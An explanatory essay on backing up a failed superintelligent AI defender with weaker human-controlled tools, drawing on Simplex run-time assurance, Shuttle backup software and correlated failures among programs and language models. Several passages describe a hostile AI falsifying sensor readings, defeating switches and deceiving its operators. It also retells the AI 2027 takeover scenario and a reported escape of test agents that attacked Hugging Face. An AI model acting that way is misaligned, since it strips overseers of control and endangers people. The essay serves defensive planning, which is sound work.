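# Weaker AI tools under human control as a backup for a failed superintelligent defender

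## What is a fallback layer of weaker AI tools, and what would it have to replace?

A superintelligent AI would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Some writers on AI hope that such a system could serve as a primary defender, protecting humanity from catastrophes that people handle badly on their own, such as engineered pandemics, asteroid strikes, large cyberattacks and dangerous AI systems. If it failed, people would turn to the fallback layer, which consists of weaker AI tools, the machines that run them, the staff who direct them and the procedures the staff follow. The tools may be narrow programs or general models, and they act only under human direction.

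*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, lists six chains of reasoning, from five speakers, for the view that superintelligent AI would solve existential threats, meaning threats to humanity's survival or to its whole future. Such a guardian would watch for these threats, prevent them where possible and respond to the rest.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined a guardian AI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a massive force of robots. Its built-in goals would include blocking technologies that threatened its mission and handing over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It was meant to give people more time before the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence. In a later journal version, *Should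 Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel allowed that the delay might be permanent, in which case the guardian would have to work indefinitely without failing.

A world that relies on one such system has a single point of failure, because one fault can stop monitoring, prevention and response together. Goertzel did give the Nanny safeguards, including a strong inhibition against acts that most people would oppose and a mandate to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its goals. But these safeguards are part of the system, so a deep enough fault could disable them too. Goertzel also considered the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake. His entire reply was "Oops," and the article includes no backup.

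According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think that making even a limited guardian, or "Nanny", safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, limiting the guardian's powers does not remove the need to plan for its failure.

### Who has argued for a backup

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) called on governments to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Companies would instead build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three and stays under human control. In the essay's chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre judges that institutions equipped with such tools could probably manage the risks the tools bring, but admits that they might fail. The essay proposes these tools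 in place of a superintelligence, so it does not consider keeping them as a backup for one. It leaves open that humanity might build more independent systems later, once it knows how to do so safely. The tools would already exist by then, and people could keep them as a backup.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, comes closer to the idea of a backup in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He worries that one dominant AI would remove "our ability to have countermeasures" if it became misaligned.

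Work that directly addresses fallbacks is mostly about today's AI. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) proposes that banks and other regulated firms each have an explicit plan for carrying on when an AI supplier fails. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of the legal power to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) proposes safeguards for cases where the halt fails, including redundancy and fallbacks that do not depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) looks further ahead and lists "fallback capacity" among the things that would keep people from gradually losing control of their affairs to AI. None of these works proposes weaker tools as the stand-in for a failed superintelligent defender, so applying them to that case is an inference.

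### Outage, missed threat, hostile failure

In an outage, the defender stops working but does no harm. Something like this happened on a small scale in June 2026. The US government told the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers had access to Mythos 5 at the time, according to Perez. Because of the order, they lost a defensive tool that was working normally. Access returned in stages, the last on July 1.

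In a missed threat, the defender is working, but something deceives or defeats it. Suppose an engineered virus produces early cases that look like seasonal flu in all the data the defender monitors. The defender keeps reporting that all is well, so nothing prompts anyone to switch to the backup. Shelby describes a commercial version called silent degradation, in which a bank's credit-scoring model is used on a new kind of customer. It keeps answering on time and every availability check is normal, but its decisions get steadily worse. Shelby's remedy is to monitor whether the answers are right and to decide in advance how wrong they must be for the service to count as failed. That is feasible for credit scores, since the bank eventually learns which loans are repaid. It would be much harder for a defender whose judgements people cannot easily check.

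In a hostile failure, the defender acts against the people it was meant to protect. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025, describes such an attack, which Buterin retells. An AI called Consensus-1, which has gained control of the world, builds factories and solar panels around human settlements for about three months. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

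The tools would have a very different task after each of these failures. After an outage, they only need to be good enough to handle ordinary threats. An asteroid, for example, is no harder to deflect because a superintelligence used to watch for it, though some threats may have grown if people let older defences lapse. After a missed threat, the tools have to deal with something that a stronger system has already failed to stop. A weaker version of the same analysis is unlikely to work, so they would need different data or a different method. In a hostile failure, the tools have to counter the stronger system itself, which may well have information about the tools, the staff and the plans.

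The capability gap is the difference in ability between the tools and the system they must replace or resist. It matters least in an outage and most in a hostile failure. But people might not know at first which kind of failure had occurred. If the defender stops responding, it may have broken down, been disabled by an attacker, or stopped deliberately.

### What the layer could contain

Narrow programs take the least computation of any part of the fallback layer. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the general model GPT-4, according to *Engineering the future*. "Weaker" refers to a tool's overall ability, since systems of this type still beat people at their particular tasks. However, they can fail on unusual cases.

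Older or smaller general models would cover problems that nobody has written a narrow program for. They can read reports, write code and help people plan. The June 2026 order covered only two of Anthropic's most capable models, so a weaker model is the obvious substitute in a similar outage. Companies already route work to weaker models for other reasons. For example, Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model as a safety measure.

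The layer also needs hardware that works offline, with the models and plans already on it, and people who have practised using it. Without practice, people may not use equipment even when it is available. Perez recounts how, in February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston and died ten days later. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the stop button, though it was marked and within reach.

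Finally, people can install some defences before anything goes wrong. Buterin lists air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and sensors that pick up new viruses. Aguirre wants a national effort to rewrite existing software so that its security can be verified. A filter or a well-built program keeps working even if the defender fails, and it needs little human effort during the emergency, so installed defences are the part of the layer least affected by the capability gap.

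### Weaker and independent are separate claims

The proposal requires tools that are both weaker (less capable) than the defender and independent of it, meaning that they don't share its causes of failure. A tool can meet one requirement without the other. A small model trained on the defender's outputs (distillation) would be weaker but could inherit the defender's blind spots. A second superintelligence from a rival company might be independent, but it would not be weaker.

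The tools are kept weak so that people can control them. Aguirre sets a demanding standard for control. People should be closely involved in what a tool does, and where it acts alone, a guarantee should limit its scope. By a guarantee, Aguirre means a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that number. Engineers can sometimes provide this for a short program with a simple property, but nobody knows how to provide it for a superintelligence.

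Independence is there so that the layer is still standing when the defender falls. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when several layers fail together because they share a weakness, a supplier or an enemy. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running AI agent:

- the model
- its connections to other tools and services
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
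- the processors
- the power supply

This list also works as a checklist for a backup, because anything on it that the tools share with the defender can make both fail at once. Shared training data and shared designers belong on the checklist too, although they are harder to see. Shelby similarly argues that when many financial firms build on the same few models, they acquire a common dependency that no single firm can see. Experiments are needed to find out whether models from different makers fail on different problems.

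An incident in July 2026 shows that a separate defence can stop an attack without waiting for the developer of the attacking AI to notice the problem. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and broke out onto the internet. Some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez writes that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. This is only modest evidence that a fallback layer would work against a superintelligence. The agents seemed mainly interested in how the test scored them, according to an outside investigation that Perez cites, and a superintelligence bent on defeating its opponents would be much harder to stop.

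### Where the tools fit in defence in depth

Defence in depth means protection by several layers, so that a threat must get through all of them to do its worst. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), distinguished three. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, because some people survive and can rebuild. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is then

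p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. Halving any one of the three halves p.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that they did not consider interactions between the layers. A defender that runs all three layers is an extreme case, since its failure raises c, g and e together. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that with a working defender one threat in ten gets past each layer, so p is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the defender fails and what remains stops only half the threats at each layer, p rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight, which is 125 times as high. Tools that restored only the response layer to its old strength would cut p to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in forty. That is 25 times as high as with a working defender, but one-fifth as high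 as with no tools.

Which layer the tools should strengthen depends on the threat. Once a large asteroid hits, a response has almost no chance of keeping the damage from going global, so g is close to 1 and effort spent on response is mostly wasted. Tools would do more good in prevention, by scanning the sky, and in resilience, by helping to secure food. An epidemic starts small, so an early response is worth much more than a late one. For threats that spread this way, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend early detection, plans that people can carry out quickly, and plans that the catastrophe itself cannot block. They give the example of a plan for a power cut, which should not be kept on a computer. By the same reasoning, the plan for the defender's failure should not be kept on the defender's own systems.

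Resilience depends least on AI, since much of it is a matter of food, geography and government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the work as preserving essential functions, then stabilising, then recovering, and stresses that the preparations must come before the disruption. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, found none resilient to all of them. Decentralisation was one of the factors that recurred across risks, and it limits the damage from any single point of failure. That is also a reason not to keep the whole fallback layer in one country or under one agency.

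All three layers are weaker against an opponent that plans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for cases in which a deliberate actor, human or machine, tries to reach everybody. They point out that such an actor can anticipate people's plans for survival and act against them. A hostile primary defender would be such an actor, and it would have spent years running the layers it now had to get through.

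## How can a weaker system protect people when a stronger one fails?

Aircraft and spacecraft already carry backups that are much less capable than their primary systems. These backups only have to keep people safe, which is often much easier than doing everything the primary system does.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A later paper by Sha, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with two programs for sorting a list. Bubble Sort is slow but simple enough for a programmer to prove correct, while the other program is fast but too complicated to verify. The programmer can still use the fast program safely by adding a small verified component, which lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order.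 If the check fails, or the fast program misses its deadline, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correct list, and at worst has to wait for it. Sha notes that this holds for any fast program, and even for a person sorting by hand.

This is the best engineering argument for a fallback layer of weaker tools. The guarantee depends only on the check and the simple program, so it holds even when the complicated program is a superintelligence that nobody knows how to verify, provided that the superintelligence cannot tamper with either of them.

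### How Simplex works

Few real tasks are as easy to check as a sorted list. A monitor on an aircraft usually cannot tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks something less demanding, namely whether the aircraft would still be recoverable after obeying the command. It combines a complex, high-performance controller, a simple, trusted controller and a monitor that chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes a repeating loop:

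1. Sensors take readings, and a model turns them into an estimate of the system's current state.
2. The complex controller and the simple controller each work out a command.
3. The monitor predicts where the complex controller's command would lead.
4. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there, the monitor passes the complex command on. Otherwise it sends the simple controller's command.

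One early prototype balanced a rod upright on a moving cart. Developers could load untested control programs while the prototype was running, because a simple controller took over whenever the rod went outside set limits.

The monitor has to switch before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on designs of this family, explain why by distinguishing two sets of situations. The constraint set contains every state in which no harm has happened yet. The safe set is a part of it, containing only those states from which the controller can avoid harm for all future time. In symbols, if x(t) is the state at time t and S is the safe set, then

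x(t₀) in S implies x(t) in S for every t ≥ t₀.

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set, since it has not hit anything, but it is not in the safe set. For a car at distance d from the wall whose brakes slow it at a rate a, the safe speeds v are those with

v² ≤ 2ad.

A car 25 metres from a wall can stop in time from up to 20 metres per second if its brakes slow it at 8 metres per second squared. If the brakes are half as strong, the limit drops to about 14 metres per second.

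The recoverable region is the set of situations from which the backup can still keep people safe, and its size depends on how good the backup is. Weak brakes can still prevent a crash if the driver applies them earlier. By analogy, AI tools much weaker than the failed defender can still be useful, but they can handle a narrower range of emergencies and must start earlier.

### What the backup can leave out

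Simplex only helps when designers can separate a minimal set of functions from the desirable extras, and Crenshaw calls it useless for other problems. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of university lecture slides based on Sha's, gives the example of power steering. The motor makes steering easy, but if it loses power, a mechanical linkage still lets the driver steer with more effort. A superintelligent defender might cure diseases and foresee threats years ahead. Weaker tools that only kept an outbreak from becoming a global catastrophe would be the equivalent of the mechanical linkage.

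Leaving things out should also make the backup more reliable. The slides model the chance that a program runs for time t without failing as

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort that developers spend on it and k is a constant. Suppose kCt/E is 0.1 for a complex program that gets the whole budget, so that it fails about 9.5% of the time. If developers split the budget among three equally complex versions and take a majority vote, each version fails 26% of the time and the vote fails about 17% of the time, which is worse than having one version. If they instead spend a fifth of the budget on a backup one-tenth as complex, the primary fails about 12% of the time and the backup about 5%. Both fail together only about 0.6% of the time. These figures assume that the programs fail independently and that the voting or switching always works.

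The formula is a postulate, though, not a measured law. Wassyng and Maibaum (2012) point out that engineers do not know how to measure complexity effectively, which makes it hard to test experimentally how complexity affects errors.

### The Space Shuttle's backup software

The Boeing 777 has a backup of this type. Its normal controller is sophisticated software that Boeing wrote for the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been flying for over 25 years. Sha adds that the normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions the secondary one can handle.

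Four of the Space Shuttle's computers ran identical copies of the primary flight software, which protected the crew if a computer broke but not if the software itself contained an error. A review panel called this an unnecessary risk, according to Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*. In a companion paper, Humphrey and Price describe the three remedies NASA considered: add more checks to the primary software, pay a completely isolated team to write a full second version, or have a "semi-isolated" team write a reduced one. The primary's designers thought they had already put in every practical check, and a full second version would have cost too much. NASA chose the reduced version and ran it on a fifth computer as a backup.

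The Shuttle's backup software was originally meant to steady the vehicle long enough for the crew to bail out, and it had about 12,000 words of code for the first landing tests. For flights into orbit it also had to navigate and guide the Shuttle, and it grew to almost 100,000 words, compared with more than 400,000 for the primary software. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, an account of the Shuttle's design, explains that earlier spacecraft could use simpler backups because their crews only needed to parachute into the sea. The Shuttle had to make a precise, unpowered landing on a runway. A fallback layer of weaker AI tools could grow in the same way if people keep adding to what it must do.

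NASA kept several things separate:

- **Programmers.** IBM wrote the primary, while Rockwell and two other contractors wrote the backup.
- **Data.** The backup sent nothing to the primary. It took only essential data from the primary, compared the copies from the different computers and checked that the values were reasonable.
- **The switch.** The crew engaged the backup by hand, through a redundant switch that moved control of the data lines, sensors, displays and steering equipment to the fifth computer, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*. Dedicated hardware carried out the change, as the *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook*, a training manual, describes.

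The Space Shuttle's primary and backup flight systems still had much in common. Cox's 2007 presentation, *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs*, shows that all five computers were of the same type and shared most of their data lines. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) adds that both programs were written in the same language and that Intermetrics independently checked both. Intermetrics had also written part of the backup. To save money, the backup's testers reused data from the primary's tests. In one case the two systems agreed closely and both were wrong. Chevers reports that the error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but that the testers did more independent analysis afterwards.

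### Was the backup ever needed?

By 1996 no crew had engaged the Shuttle's backup in flight, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). But a crew did need it in a simulator in September 1981, when all four primary computers locked up while astronauts were practising an emergency landing in Spain. The backup took over after ten seconds. The same fault had been present on the Shuttle's first flight that April, but it would have caused a lockup only if two engines had failed about a second apart.

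In *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, Orr (2015) reviewed the faults in the primary software that could have killed a crew and noted whether the backup would have saved them. Seven of these faults were present during a flight or launch attempt. The backup would have worked in three of those cases. It would have failed in one, because the primary's error would have cut off fuel to the steering jets and no other software could restore it. In the other three, success depended on the state of the vehicle or how quickly the crew acted. During one launch attempt in 1984, the crew would have had only four seconds to engage the backup after the primary tried to release the booster rockets.

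Orr also describes a 1983 fault in which a new version of the primary passed some guidance values to the backup in the wrong order. The primary would have flown perfectly, but the backup's guidance would have gone wrong as soon as the crew engaged it. Engineers caught the error before any flight, when they first tested the two together in the simulator. A fallback layer that takes data from the defender has the same weakness, and people might not discover it until the defender had failed.

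Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system, in service on these jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system cannot fly a mission; it performs one manoeuvre, at the last moment when that manoeuvre will work. The case resembles an outage because the pilot, the primary controller, had stopped controlling the jet and was not resisting the rescue.

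### The recoverable region of an outbreak

An outbreak also has a recoverable region, although people have weeks to act instead of seconds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 cases when the primary defender stops, that cases double every 5 days, and that the tools can contain an outbreak of up to 10,000 cases. Growing from 100 to 10,000 takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. The tools must therefore take effect within

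5 × 6.6 ≈ 33 days.

If the tools take effect on day 30, there are 6,400 cases and containment succeeds, but by day 40 there are 25,600 and it fails. Doubling the number of cases the tools can contain, to 20,000, gives them only 5 more days, because cases double every 5 days. Shortening the start-up by 5 days helps just as much and may well be cheaper.

People also need to know how many cases are too many at the moment they decide to switch. Suppose the tools take 20 days from that decision to have an effect, including the time to set them up and the time for their measures to slow the spread. Cases double four times in those 20 days, so the outbreak must be no larger than 10,000 ÷ 16 = 625 when people decide. An outbreak of 2,000 cases is then like the car two feet from the wall. It is still well under the limit of 10,000, but it is already too late to stop. The margin shrinks quickly if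 the disease spreads faster:

| Doubling time | Days from 100 to 10,000 cases | Largest recoverable outbreak if the tools need 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 66 | 2,500 |
| 5 days | 33 | 625 |
| 3 days | 20 | 98 |
| 2 days | 13 | 10 |

If cases double every 3 days, the original 100 cases are already slightly too many for the tools to contain, even if people decide to switch to them on the first day. The only remedies are to have the tools already running or to have a defender that always stops outbreaks before they get that large.

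Real outbreaks are less regular. Growth often slows as people change their behaviour, which would give the tools longer. But official counts miss cases. If the true number is four times the count, two of the 6.6 doublings have already happened, leaving 23 days instead of 33. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee fails when the real system differs too much from the model used to make the guarantee. People would have to plan for the fastest growth they think plausible, which means switching earlier.

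The Boeing 777 suggests that the defender, while it is still working, would need to keep threats within the range that the weaker tools can handle, even when that is less efficient. A superintelligence might be able to contain a million cases, and so might see no reason to hurry over the first thousand. But if it let an outbreak grow too large for the tools, they could not contain it during an outage.

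### Does the analogy hold for a superintelligent defender?

Simplex needs a known safe state, a backup simple enough to verify, a reliable monitor and a switch that the primary system cannot block. No source applies these conditions to a superintelligent defender, so the judgements in this table are inferences from the engineering.

| Condition | Outage | Missed threat | Hostile failure |
|---|---|---|---|
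| Known safe state | For some threats | For some threats, if people act in time | Only once people have disabled or isolated the defender |
| Backup simple enough to verify | In part | In part | In part |
| Reliable monitor | Yes | Only with data of its own | Doubtful |
| Switch the primary cannot block | Yes, if built separately | Yes, but someone must know to use it | Only if people secured every route in advance |

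**A known safe state** is one where the system can remain indefinitely under the backup's control. A car can park, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. A contained outbreak is roughly comparable. Defending computer networks is more like landing the Shuttle, which was unstable and needed active control all the way down. Attackers keep trying, so the tools can never stop. If the failed defender is hostile, its next move may make any apparently safe state unsafe.

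Engineers can verify some parts of the layer, for example by testing an air filter thoroughly or proving properties of a short program. But a general AI model, even one much weaker than the defender, is far too complicated for anyone to prove that it will behave well in an emergency. Sha's account of the 777 offers a looser standard, since he counts the 747's control laws as simple largely because they are mature and well understood. An AI model that people had used for years might earn some trust in the same way, but ordinary use would show little about how it would perform in a catastrophe that has never happened.

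An outage is the easiest failure for the monitor to detect, because the defender can send a regular signal and people can investigate if it stops. A missed threat produces no such warning. Crenshaw notes that Simplex protects only against dangers that its sensors can detect and faults that its developers thought of, and that a corrupt sensor could have made the prototype drop its rod. The weaker tools would need their own measurements of the threat, and even those might come too late. If an engineered virus is mistaken for seasonal flu until there are 3,200 cases, only about 8 of the 33 days are left.

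In a hostile failure, the defender could falsify the measurements. Much simpler software has done this. The Stuxnet worm took over an industrial control system and drove motors outside their safe speeds while showing operators readings that looked normal.

The most direct work on hostile primary systems concerns **the switch** between the primary and the backup. Early Simplex designs ran both controllers and the monitor as software on the same computer, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could reach all three. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) puts the simple controller and the monitor on a separate, trusted chip. This design keeps the plant safe even if the attacker gains full administrative control of the main computer. The chip also times the main control program, and in a prototype it could detect an intrusion that changed the running time by as little as 0.6 microseconds.

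This result depends on conditions that a superintelligent defender would not meet. Mohan and colleagues assume that the control program is simple and runs with very regular timing, that engineers update it rarely and never remotely, and that only authorised people can reach the trusted chip. A superintelligence would have no regular timing to check, and it might be able to persuade or deceive the authorised people.

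Simplex also relies on the primary having only one way to affect the plant. All its commands pass through the switch, so blocking them there stops the primary. A defender like Goertzel's Nanny, with worldwide surveillance and a robot force, could act through thousands of machines and through the people who trust it. To get the protection that Simplex gives a motor or an aircraft, people would need a separate, trusted cut-off on each route, and would have to install them all while the defender still cooperated.

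How people should hand control back to the defender also depends on how it failed. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between systems that return control to the primary as soon as the danger passes and "latched" systems, which stay on the backup until a set release condition is met. After an outage, people could reasonably return control once the defender had passed its tests. After a hostile failure, they would need a latched system with a release condition that the defender could not satisfy just by behaving well for a while.

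## Would separately built AI systems fail on the same problems?

If a primary system and its backup each fail on one occasion in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one occasion in 10,000. Engineers once hoped to get this benefit in software through N-version programming. Several teams write versions of a program from one specification without talking to each other, and a vote among the versions decides each answer. But teams that never meet can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some problems are hard for everyone.

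### How varying difficulty makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this into a formula. Consider all the programs that different teams might write for a task. Let t be the chance that a program picked at random from these fails on a given problem, so that t is high for hard problems and low for easy ones. Two programs picked separately both fail on that problem with probability t². Averaging over all the problems that come up gives

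P(both fail) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t)

where E[t] is the average of t, and Var(t) is its variance, which measures how much difficulty varies from problem to problem. Independent failures would give E[t]² alone. A variance is never negative, so the true figure is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every problem is equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of problems are easy, with t = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with t = 0.5. One version fails on

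0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

or 5.9% of problems. Independence would make both versions fail on 0.059², or 0.35%, of problems. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025

or 2.5%, about seven times as high.

A backup is needed when the first version has failed, and in those cases the second version also fails about 43% of the time (0.025 ÷ 0.059), compared with 5.9% across all problems. The rate is higher because 85% of failures happen on the hard tenth of problems, so a first failure is evidence that the problem is a hard one.

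Adding more versions reduces failures by less than it would if the versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a vote among five versions fails about 100 times less often than a single version, but with independent failures it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Voting makes failure more likely on problems where most of the possible programs fail. If 60% of them fail on a type of problem, a three-way vote fails 65% of the time, and larger votes fail more often.

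### Using different methods

Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods, as Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains. A problem that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If a and b are the two methods' chances of failing on a given problem, then

P(both fail) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

where the covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the methods tend to find the same problems hard and negative if they tend to find different ones hard. Suppose that each method still finds 10% of problems hard, but not the same 10%. Each version fails on 5.9% of problems, as before, but both fail on only about 0.11%. That is less than a third of the figure for independent failures.

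In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Researchers then switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the programs. Some pairs of faults made two programs fail together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and other pairs far less often. In the latter pairs, one program's fault always wrongly produced a 1 and the other's always wrongly produced a 0, so the two programs could not both be wrong at once. By analogy, if the primary defender tended to overlook threats, a tool that tended to report too many would complement it better than one that also tended to overlook them.

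Using different methods does not help if both teams work from the same faulty specification. Bishop found that specifications were the main source of common faults in the early experiments. In one reactor project, the specification caused only 12 of 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but only two of the specification faults. A fallback layer could have the same weakness if its tools used the defender's definition of a threat, because neither the tools nor the defender would look for anything the definition left out.

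Engineers can avoid shared failures by changing what the backup measures and how it acts, which they call functional diversity. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the example of aircraft instruments that use different physical principles to estimate speed or altitude. If the defender mistook an engineered virus for seasonal flu, a second model reading the same hospital data would probably make the same mistake, but a much simpler program that looked for unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage might not.

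### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more.

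Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed at once on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were geometric. The programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle they form at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis affected programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them.

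Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Bishop describes an effect called error masking. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any of several conditions is true. A fault in how it computes one condition is invisible whenever another condition is true, because the alarm sounds anyway. Two programs with different faults will therefore both reveal them on the same rare inputs, when none of the other conditions is true. If ordinary threats always set off several signals, a defender and its backup could look reliable for years and then both fail on the first threat that sets off only one.

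Some supporters of N-version programming blamed the result on poor development methods and weak testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics' own experiments had not tested for independence, and that a NASA group had since tested another 20 programs and also rejected independence. Better methods seem to reduce shared faults. Bishop reports that in a later flight-control experiment with stricter procedures, no similar fault appeared in more than two of the 12 versions.

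Knight and Leveson did not conclude that separate versions are useless. Their single programs failed on an average of 0.07% of tests, while groups of three programs that voted on the answer failed on an average of 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of these groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

### The same experiment with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran a total of 23 models, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million tests.

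The AI systems' programs also tended to fail on the same tests. There were 429 tests that at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference, and 87 pairs of programs from different agents failed on exactly the same tests.

Most of these failures came from one mistake, again in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the first circle can be much larger than the second.

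When Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed 419. But the groups that failed any tests failed about 416 on average, nearly as many as the worst group. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the failures peculiar to one program but left those from the shared mistake, which produced the majority answer whenever at least two of the three programs contained it.

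One specification is a narrow test, and this one is known for its difficult geometry. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems and twelve language models. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a vote among three 90%, and a vote among five 91%. The gains from voting were only 43% (three programs) and 44% (five programs) of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

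The mix of models mattered most. When all three programs came from the same model, voting delivered 27% of the possible gain, compared with 59% for the best pair of models. Changing the programming language helped a little, but changing the prompt hardly helped, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. A fallback layer made of several copies of one model with different instructions would therefore have little real diversity.

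Two other results are also discouraging for a fallback layer. Failures coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. Catastrophes are likely to be edge cases, so tests on everyday problems would make the tools look more independent than they are. Programs that failed in different ways had also often made the same mistake. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same error of judging a grid by overall quantities such as its size and ignoring how its contents were arranged.

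### Errors that language models share

Besides writing code, the tools would also answer questions, assess evidence and make forecasts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one of their datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.

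Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models built on the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this continues, the tools' mistakes will resemble the defender's more closely as the tools improve.

The evidence on that point is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker models shared. But they measured whether models fail the same tests more often than chance would predict, while Kim and colleagues measured whether models choose the same wrong answer. The choice of questions may also partly explain Kim and colleagues' result. Accurate models get the straightforward questions right, so their remaining errors are concentrated on questions with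 one very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

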